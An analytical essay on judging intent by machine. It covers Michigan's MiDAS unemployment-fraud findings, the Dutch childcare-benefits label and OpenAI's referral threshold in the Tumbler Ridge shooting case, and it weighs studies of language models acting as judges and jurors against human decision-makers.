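Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to issue findings of fraud against people who had claimed unemployment benefits. These findings were automated, meaning that no human decided the individual cases. In the Netherlands, tax officials made similar findings about parents who received childcare benefits. Both governments were judging what people had meant to do, and both later found that most of the judgements they rechecked didn't hold up.

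### How MiDAS reached a finding

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Five former claimants later sued over it, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020). The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied "logic trees", which are sets of if-then rules. The agency decided on the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code. A typical case went like this:

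1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, either by post or through an online account.
3. If the claimant didn't reply within 14 days by post or 10 days online, it recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also denied doing it on purpose.
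4. It sent out notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it had their tax refunds intercepted. If that wasn't enough, the agency took money from their wages.

The court noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant had intentionally misled the agency. If the two claimants who typed 900 had lived in Michigan and ignored the questionnaire, MiDAS would have recorded both as having committed fraud. If the first claimant had replied that they thought "earnings" meant take-home pay but ticked the wrong box, the finding would have been the same.

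An older version of the form asked claimants whether an overpayment resulted from a mistake. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, advised the agency to cut back on answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as this one. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. But it recommended explaining the accusation clearly, telling claimants that they had to reply, and having an examiner review each decision. The agency's new form didn't include the facts behind the accusation or warn that silence would lead to a finding of fraud, and the agency let MiDAS issue findings without an examiner.

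Some of the mismatches weren't real either. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but claimants reported them by the week, so the agency sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone might earn $1,300 a week for seven weeks, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other six. Averaging would turn the $9,100 into $700 for every week of the quarter, and the claimant would appear to have hidden a job while claiming. Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. She argued that the figure came from averaging.

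### Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire

Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, collected benefits from January to June 2013. Her case began with a former employer's objection that she had quit voluntarily, not with a wage mismatch, and a human examiner opened the fraud case in May 2014. MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She didn't reply. By then she hadn't claimed benefits for ten months, and she later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving letters in her account unread.

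More than a year later, in May 2015, the agency used MiDAS to find that she had committed fraud, on the basis that she hadn't responded. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. In one notice, the agency explained why it thought she had left her job voluntarily. In another, it accused her of intentionally misleading it, but the district court found that notices of this kind didn't include the agency's reasons for thinking a misstatement was intentional.

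Cahoo may have quit and may have known that this made her ineligible, but an unread questionnaire from 2014 is very weak evidence of what she intended when she claimed benefits in 2013.

The other plaintiffs' cases do not appear to have been fully automated. Michelle Davison's questionnaire went to an address where she said she no longer lived, and agency employees appear to have made the finding against her themselves. She later won on appeal. Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires in 2012 but ignored two more because he thought they were duplicates. Two years later, an employee typed his old answers into MiDAS, which closed his cases about four hours afterwards. The agency eventually reversed the findings against him.

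Kristen Mendyk agreed that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. During her bankruptcy she signed a judgment admitting fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, about a fifth of what the agency had once demanded. An innocent person might well have taken that deal, so even her admission doesn't settle what she intended.

### What the 93% measured

The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from a review of 22,427 automated findings, which the agency carried out with the US Department of Labor and finished in November 2016 (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). Of those findings, 20,965 turned out not to be fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* applies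 the 93% figure to the whole system rather than to the reviewed findings alone.

The agency then reviewed every unappealed fraud penalty from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: automated findings | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
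| Full review: passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review: all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

This is why later accounts differ. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* gives 85% and 44%, while WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the combined figure. The 85% figure is the better one for automated findings as a whole because it covers far more of them.

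These percentages don't show how many people had done nothing wrong. Reports of the first review say only that the findings were overturned or not fraudulent. In the full review, the agency checked whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had attempted fraud. It reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. The agency had an obvious interest in describing its mistakes this way, but if that description is accurate, MiDAS correctly identified an overpayment in most of these cases and was wrong only about intent.

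A reversal doesn't prove that a claimant was honest. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which the agency published partway through the full review, breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud, but the agency had no good evidence of it.

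Human investigators probably did help, but the table doesn't show that they were much more accurate than the software, because they saw different cases and could apply the same logic trees. A reversal rate of 44% is still terrible for an accusation of fraud.

Appeals didn't make up for this. The state auditor found that only 8% of the computer's appealed fraud findings were upheld in full, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. But appeals resolved just 4,955 cases from the period, about one in fourteen of those the agency counted. People can't appeal a finding they don't know about, and some plaintiffs said they first learned of theirs when the government took their tax refund.

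### The settlements and the new law

Cahoo's lawsuit is easy to confuse with two others that ended in settlements. In *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal case, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. Carr reports that in January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

Cahoo and the other remaining plaintiffs did less well. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) granted two agency supervisors immunity because no clearly established law prohibited the procedures they were accused of creating. The court didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, but it found that the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices and given them a chance to appeal before taking any money. That finding is hard to reconcile with how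 little some of them say they knew.

The agency had switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, and the state legislature made the change permanent with *House Bill No. 4982* (2016). The agency may no longer find fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was wilful or intentional. The agency must also get weekly wage information from the employer before it can establish fraud from unreported earnings, and it may not use averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits. Legislators later cut the penalty for a first offence, which under the *Michigan Employment Security Act* now equals the amount obtained by fraud.

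The weekly wage rule may matter as much as the human examiner, because it improves the evidence. An employee reviewing averaged wages and an unanswered questionnaire has no more evidence of the claimant's intent than MiDAS had. The law requires that employee to determine intent independently, but it doesn't list what counts as evidence of intent.

The Michigan Supreme Court (2021) also distinguished eligibility for benefits from fraud, which involves "a culpable mental state". Intent can now affect even repayment in the state. The agency must waive the debt of someone who gave wrong wage information without meaning to mislead, if the employer also gave wrong figures or none.

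### The Dutch label

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits to parents in advance and reclaimed money if it later found a problem. For years it took an "all or nothing" approach. If a parent had not paid part of their own contribution or had left out a signature, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, even though the childcare provider had already been paid. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, covers this approach and its consequences.

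Parents who couldn't afford to repay could ask for a personal payment plan. The authority would set monthly instalments according to their finances and usually stop collecting after two years. But it refused a plan if it thought the debt was probably due to malice or gross negligence. Parents with that label had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and those who fell behind could lose their car or their home. They could also be refused help with their debts.

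Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. In a random check, the government found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by present-day criteria. It counted a label as unjustified if officials hadn't properly recorded the reason, if there was no clear evidence of malice or gross negligence, or if nobody had told the parent the grounds. As in Michigan, the percentage doesn't measure how many people were honest, because a parent who had lied would be among the 94% if the official hadn't properly recorded the reason for the label.

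The inquiry attributes the label to officials, often a single assessor, and doesn't describe software assigning it. Internal memos from 2019 estimated that the authority had rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal plans because of malice or gross negligence, commonly because the parent had been late to report that childcare had stopped. Software may have had more influence on which parents the authority checked, but its risk profiles, some of which included nationality, were outside the inquiry's remit.

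It is less clear whether a fixed amount of debt triggered the label. The authority did use a financial threshold, and the label fell mostly on parents with childcare debts partly because those debts were large. An official memo from February 2016 proposed labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000 by default, without verification, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. When the inquiry reported, nobody had established whether officials carried out this proposal.

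A threshold like that would be an even worse test of intent than silence. Benefits were highest for parents on low incomes, and the "all or nothing" approach turned small errors into large debts. The threshold would flag a parent who forgot a signature and owed €10,000 as a result, but not one who lied to get a €2,000 benefit and owed only that amount.

The label also did not distinguish deliberate wrongdoing from carelessness. An official who only has to decide whether to label a parent doesn't need to work out which applies, or say what a careful parent would have done differently.

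The government now compensates parents who did owe the money but were wrongly labelled. According to the Dutch benefits office's page *O/GS compensation* (O/GS is the Dutch abbreviation for the label), these parents had often just forgotten to provide information, and they receive 30% of the amount they had to repay.

### Rules in place of evidence

The Michigan agency needed findings of intent, had almost no evidence of it, and wrote rules that produced the findings anyway. Dutch officials did much the same with late paperwork. Although these cases are sometimes told as warnings about artificial intelligence, MiDAS didn't try to work out what claimants intended. A person following the Michigan rules would, though more slowly, have made the same mistake about Cahoo.

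The speed of MiDAS still mattered, and Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud grew fivefold soon after the system started. The reluctant staff that CSG complained about had been a safeguard of sorts, because someone who has to accuse a particular person may hesitate. MiDAS moved one of Mendyk's cases from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, outside office hours. The agency also had little financial reason to slow down. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a fund that grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

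Requiring a human decision is therefore a sensible response to MiDAS, but it wouldn't have been enough in the Netherlands. A ban on purely automated decisions, which European law also restricts, would not protect a parent whom an official had labelled.

### What a language model would change

Michigan's questionnaire let claimants add a statement and evidence, but MiDAS followed the boxes they ticked. A current language model, given each file and anything the claimant had written, could have flagged a conflict between a ticked box and a statement that the claimant hadn't realised holiday pay counted as earnings. It might also have flagged the returned letters in Mendyk's file, or Cole's supposed earnings of $733.45 every week.

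The agency's breakdown of reversals gives a rough idea of how much this would help. In 7.5% of them, the agency had received relevant information after its decision and not used it, so a model that reread the file could have caught the problem. In another 15%, staff learned something new by contacting the claimant. A model could have drafted questions for the claimant, but they would have helped only if the agency had sent them and waited for the answers. The 72% that relied on averaged wages mostly needed weekly figures from employers, which a model could not have got by rereading the file.

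A model that read claimants' explanations and simply believed the good ones would penalise people who write badly, because a cheat may describe a misunderstanding more fluently than someone who actually misunderstood the form. The model would need to check explanations against other evidence, such as whether the claimant had reported holiday pay correctly on an earlier claim. The agency also couldn't safely train the model on its own past findings, since it later reversed 85% of the automated ones.

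A language model might have made no difference in Cahoo's case. She hadn't written anything for it to read, and nobody could tell from her file whether she had intended to deceive the agency. A good model might have said that it couldn't tell, as GPT-4 did when researchers asked whether Lisa knew about the curtains. But the agency's rules didn't allow for that answer. Unless the agency changed them so that a lack of evidence meant no finding of fraud, it would still have sent her a bill for $28,380 on top of the benefits.

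## Judging dangerous intent from conversations with chatbots

When Michigan's agency accused people of fraud, it was judging what they had meant to do months earlier, but companies that run chatbots sometimes have to judge what a user might do next. A benefits agency that can't tell whether someone lied can drop the matter and lose some money. When a chatbot company can't tell whether a user is planning a shooting, doing nothing could lead to deaths, but calling the police could put a harmless person through a frightening investigation.

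### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company behind ChatGPT screens conversations:

1. Automated systems scan what users write. They include classifiers, blocklists, language models that reason about the text, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known ones.
2. Trained staff read a flagged conversation, together with the messages around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
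3. Investigators examine the few cases that suggest serious harm in the real world, using structured criteria.
4. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Most cases end with the second step, and banned users can appeal. OpenAI said on an earlier page, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it wasn't referring users who might harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

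OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewers see more of the conversation, but they still have only what the user wrote.

### One question, four users

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what goes through a school attacker's mind on the morning of the attack. The user might be a novelist, a pupil frightened by a lockdown drill, a bullied teenager who imagines revenge but would never carry it out, or someone planning an attack.

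The rest of the conversation can help tell these users apart. The novelist may have already pasted in three chapters. A plan usually requires further steps, as Bratman pointed out, so a user who keeps returning to practical questions about one real place is more worrying than one who asks about a character's feelings. OpenAI says that some risks become visible only over a long conversation or several conversations. But novelists research practical details too, and someone with a plan can claim to be writing a novel. The chatbot could ask why the user wants to know, though someone planning an attack has even more reason to lie than a claimant facing a penalty.

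### The Tumbler Ridge account

According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities" in June 2025. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, write that employees then debated whether to alert the Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided the conversations didn't meet its threshold.

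About a dozen employees reportedly took part in the debate, but accounts differ on what they wanted. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) quotes Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived the later attack with severe injuries, as saying that 12 employees argued for contacting the authorities. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs now suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the authorities.

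OpenAI banned the account and didn't contact the police. Its vice president of global policy later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

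Police had dealt with Van Rootselaar before because of her mental health. OpenAI's reviewers had no obvious way of knowing that, and the police didn't know about the conversations. A referral would have given the police both pieces of information, which is a good argument for referring some cases that look inconclusive from the conversation alone.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, so the ban hadn't stopped her from using ChatGPT and had split the evidence about her between two accounts.

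In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago", with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a means and a time. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

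Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed, and OpenAI didn't answer. If they changed before the attack, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked OpenAI to recheck past flagged conversations. According to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, Solomon said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him this was already under way.

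### What a threshold of imminent risk asks for

A reviewer could be trying to predict what a user will do, establish what the user intends now, or decide whether the user deserves blame. These judgements can differ for the same user. Someone who has settled on an attack a year from now has the intention but poses no imminent risk. Someone in a rage may be about to hurt a person without having planned anything. A user who sends a threat as a cruel joke deserves some blame, but may neither intend nor commit any violence.

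OpenAI's threshold of "imminent and credible risk" requires a prediction. An intention is good evidence, because people often do what they plan to do, but the threshold doesn't strictly require one. O'Leary said reviewers hadn't found "credible and imminent planning", which does require an intention. OpenAI no longer insists on a target, a means and a time, so it has moved from looking for a plan towards estimating a risk.

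Neither version requires a judgement about whether the user is to blame. A referral can therefore be based on much weaker evidence than a conviction, as long as the police treat it as a reason to check on someone and not as an accusation. A ban is closer to blame, since OpenAI uses it to tell users that they have done something unacceptable.

Almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack. Van Rootselaar may not have decided on anything in June 2025. OpenAI could then have been right that no attack was imminent, and still have been wrong to make imminence the test. Dropping that requirement has a cost, though. People change their minds, so predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, and they come to depend more on what sort of person someone seems to be. (European law already bans predicting crime from profiling alone.)

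### A father's photographs

Screening also harms people who have done nothing wrong. In 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his small son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, where an automated system flagged them as child sexual abuse. Google closed the account, and he lost his email, contacts and phone number. The police searched his data and concluded that no crime had occurred, but the investigator struggled to reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022.

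Google's system correctly identified what the photographs showed but was wrong about why the father had taken them, which the nurse's request would have explained. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images they find, which gives them a reason to report doubtful cases too.

Conversations with chatbots have also led to arrests on weak evidence of intent. In 2025, a 13-year-old in Florida used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. The school's monitoring software, Gaggle, raised an alert, and the police arrested him. He said he was trolling a friend who had annoyed him.

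The Associated Press reported in the same year that Gaggle had produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in the schools of Lawrence, Kansas. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and over 200 came from homework. A system that looked only for planned shootings would produce a much higher share of false alarms, because planned shootings are far rarer than the other problems school software looks for, such as bullying and self-harm.

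### Why most flags are false

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. An automated detector flags 90% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, even though it sounds very accurate. Bayes' rule applies here as before, but with a prior probability of one in a million instead of one in ten.

The table adds two kinds of human review, using invented figures. The lenient reviewers refer 90% of the planners they see and 1% of the harmless users. The strict reviewers, who require an explicit target, means and time, refer 20% of the planners and 0.02% of the harmless users.

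| Who gets through | Planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag only | 90 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Flag and lenient review | 81 | about 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| Flag and strict review | 18 | about 20 | about 1 in 2 |

Better evidence of intent greatly reduces false flags. The lenient review removes 99% of them and loses only nine planners. Each person it still flags has a one-in-13 chance of being a planner, which is nowhere near enough to punish anyone, but many people would think it justified a discreet check by the police. About half the people flagged by the strict review are planners, but it misses 82 of the 100 planners. OpenAI's move to more flexible criteria is a step from the strict review towards the lenient one, so it should catch more planners and also send the police to more harmless people.

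The review figures are probably too optimistic, because they depend on reviewers noticing something the detector missed. If the detector flagged a novelist's conversation because it reads exactly like a plan, a reviewer may make the same mistake. Information from outside the conversation, such as earlier contact with the police, would help more. But a company doesn't normally have that information, and collecting it would mean investigating all 100,000 flagged users, nearly all of them harmless.

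No realistic improvement removes the problem entirely. For half of the automated flags alone to be right while the detector still catches 90 planners, it could wrongly flag at most 90 of the other 100 million users, or less than one in a million. The rarity of attacks also makes the detector hard to test. A company learns of very few, and a user who plans one and then gives up looks the same in its records as a user who never meant it. So a company could measure how many flags its reviewers dismiss, but it couldn't be confident of a figure like the 90%.

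### The lawsuits

Several families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026, shortly after Altman apologised for not notifying the police. Witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting announced 30 more lawsuits in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026).

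The province itself sued on 21 September. It accuses OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product, and it wants compensation, including the cost of a new school. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass* quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them all. It argued that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, and that the company had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff had cited the duty of California psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist.

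According to Infobae, OpenAI also points out that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that starting in November 2025, use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three. The first point is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's new criteria, which don't require a user to name a target. The second is weak evidence either way, because people write less about violence when they lose interest in it, but also when they start preparing for it.

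No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). On 17 December she will hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. In a separate Florida case over a 2025 university shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

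### A duty to report?

Canada has no law that tells chatbot companies when to report a threatening conversation. In June, the government introduced House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), now before parliament, which would require a new Digital Safety Commission to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, but they would not create a legal duty to report.

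The Government of British Columbia (2026) welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" the province had asked for. A parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and the bill must then pass both houses.

The bill's wording is much broader than OpenAI's threshold, since it doesn't mention imminence and requires only grounds to suspect a risk. A one-in-13 chance would surely meet that standard, and one in 1,100 arguably would too. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. But he also objects to leaving the decision to a company threshold that no outsider can examine. Guidelines could address both problems if the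 Commission also collected figures on how many users each company refers and what the police find.

The law professor Michael Geist raised a different objection in March, when ministers were considering adding chatbots to an earlier online harms bill. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), he argued that identifying dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges, which that bill deliberately excluded. His objection matters less for OpenAI, which already scans conversations, than for a company that doesn't. Bill C-34 says it doesn't require companies to search for harmful content. If Parliament added a strict duty to report what they find, a company could reduce its legal risk by searching less.

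### Reading the logs afterwards

Anyone who reads Van Rootselaar's conversations now will know what she did. Knowing this is likely to make OpenAI's reviewers seem more negligent, just as the victim's identity made Peter Garmess seem more negligent, because messages that looked ambiguous in June 2025 look like warnings to readers who know what happened in February 2026. A fairer test would mix her flagged conversations with others that OpenAI's systems flagged in the same month, and ask experienced reviewers who didn't know the outcome which ones they would refer.

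The same problem affects claims about what a different decision would have achieved. The police might have visited and prevented the attack, or they might have found nothing they could act on. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it told the government that its new criteria would cover the account, and it didn't say how many other accounts the criteria would cover.

Some employees wanted to call the police in June 2025 without knowing what would happen, so hindsight can't explain their recommendation. It is the best evidence that the danger was visible at the time. To judge how good that evidence is, a court would also need to know how often the same employees had wanted to report users who never hurt anyone.

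## Whether moral judgement about people may be delegated

Courts, benefit agencies and chatbot companies already use software when they judge people, and they could delegate more of that judgement to it. The main objections concern accuracy, respect and accountability. Better software would answer only the objection about accuracy, though critics often raise all three without distinguishing them.

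### Do machines judge worse than people?

The accuracy argument is the simplest:

1. AI systems often misjudge what people intended.
2. We shouldn't leave verdicts about blame to a judge who often misjudges intent.
3. So we shouldn't leave such verdicts to AI systems.

Premise 1 is true of many systems but may not stay true. Even the best model in Yu and colleagues' test often graded blame differently from the experts, but developers keep improving their models. Premise 2 would disqualify many human judges as well. Since somebody has to decide the case, the choice should depend on whether a machine would make more or worse mistakes than the person it replaces.

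In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already tried on 31 US federal judges. The versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had done the same experiment resembled the model. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study, Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o's rulings didn't change even when they told it to consider sympathy.

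Whether the judges or the model did better depends on whether sympathy should count. Posner and Saran lean towards the judges because they assume experience makes people better at judging. But a judge who goes easier on a likeable defendant may be making a mistake that legal rules exist to prevent. The experiment also provides little evidence about intent, because neither factor changed what the defendant had meant to do.

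The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported a further experiment about which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

Models are also more consistent than judges in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and found that the models' sentences varied much less. That is an advantage for defendants, who shouldn't get an extra year in prison because of which judge was on duty. But it doesn't show that the sentences were right, since a program that gave everyone five years would also be perfectly consistent.

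In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a mock-jury experiment on sexual assault cases with GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied details such as the defendant's race and social status and the number of allegations. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to find a defendant guilty, but had similar biases. Consistency makes a bias more dangerous in one way, because a biased model could affect every trial in the country rather than the few that a biased juror affects.

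### Three AI jurors and a stare

A mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025 depended on the defendant's intent. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, based it on a juvenile case he had handled, according to UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025). Henry Justus, a 17-year-old Black student, stood behind a 15-year-old white student while someone else demanded the younger boy's money. The victim described Justus's stare as "menacing". Prosecutors argued that his presence and position were enough to make him an accomplice.

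*UNC Law holds mock AI jury*, from the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media, describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were the jury. A librarian transcribed the testimony and arguments and gave them to the models during the trial. At first, Claude's responses favoured acquittal, Grok's were undecided and ChatGPT's leaned towards conviction. After several rounds of discussion, all three acquitted the defendant, Justus, because the prosecution hadn't proved that he shared the robber's intent. In the real case, the judge quickly convicted the defendant, and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

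One trial can't show who judges better, especially without an independent record of what the real defendant intended. The models and the judge also had different evidence. Much of the case against Justus concerned how he stood and looked, and a transcript contains only other people's descriptions of that. The judge in the real case could watch the witnesses, which provided more information but also more ways to be misled.

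Unanimity among three models is weaker evidence than unanimity among three strangers, because the models' developers train them on much of the same text and ChatGPT changed its vote after reading the others' arguments. Still, the models treated ambiguous evidence as a reason not to find intent, which Michigan's fraud software couldn't do.

### What human judges get wrong

The case for delegation begins with the faults of human judges, which *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews. Judges say they weigh many factors when they set bail, but in one experiment a two-factor rule best predicted the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Asylum judges' decisions differ enormously, even where courts assign cases at random. Experiments have also found that judges and jurors show hindsight bias and tend to treat people from other groups differently.

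A defendant's appearance matters as well. For *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used an algorithm to predict from the mugshot alone whether a judge would jail a defendant. The photograph accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions.

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss in detail. Kleinberg's team chose bail decisions in which judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. Judges released defendants whose risk the algorithm estimated at 75% nearly as often as those it estimated at 48%. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up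 to 41.9% without increasing crime. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it partly by comparing strict and lenient judges who were randomly assigned cases.

They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. Following this model's predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did, probably because the model picks up a judge's general policy but not the effects of a bad morning or a defendant's irritating manner. If so, a machine could help judges apply their own standards without having better ones.

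Algorithms can also do worse than judges. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges who followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk score, would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than they did on their own.

All these algorithms predict what somebody will do, and a court can find out later whether a released defendant turned up. A finding of intent can rarely be checked in this way, so it would be hard to show that a machine had become better than people at judging intent. Researchers could run an experiment in which volunteers fill in forms and some are paid to cheat. They would then know who had cheated deliberately, although people who cheat on request may not behave like people who cheat for money they need.

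### Being owed a judge who can be answered

In *404 Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) accepts that AI can present the facts, state the law and offer an opinion as a judge does, but denies that it can therefore do a judge's job. One reason for thinking so comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson discussed "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show us. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you resent only the second person.

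Strawson contrasted this with an "objective attitude", in which we see someone as a problem to manage or a patient to treat. He thought the objective attitude was sometimes appropriate, for example towards someone in the grip of a delusion, but that we couldn't take it towards everybody all the time. The respect argument builds on this contrast:

1. To blame someone is to address them as a person who has reasons and can answer for them.
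2. Only a judge who can understand those reasons, and whom the accused can answer back, is able to do that.
3. A machine isn't such a judge.
4. So a machine that condemns someone fails to give them the respect they are owed, even if its verdict is correct.

Many official penalties have little to do with blame, so one might reject premise 1. Few people who get a parking ticket feel that anyone resents them. But this objection only narrows the argument. An agency can ask a claimant to repay 300 euros without addressing them as a wrongdoer, though it clearly does so if it sends a letter accusing them of lying.

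Premise 2 sets a standard that human judges often fail to meet. A caseworker may never speak to the claimant, and a defendant can't reason with the jurors after they leave the courtroom. Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, would reply that jurors still imagine what it is like to be the defendant and feel the seriousness of possibly hurting an innocent person. Conscientious jurors do, but a defendant has no guarantee of getting them. A claimant who belongs to a group that local officials despise might reasonably feel more insulted by the officials' judgement than by a program's.

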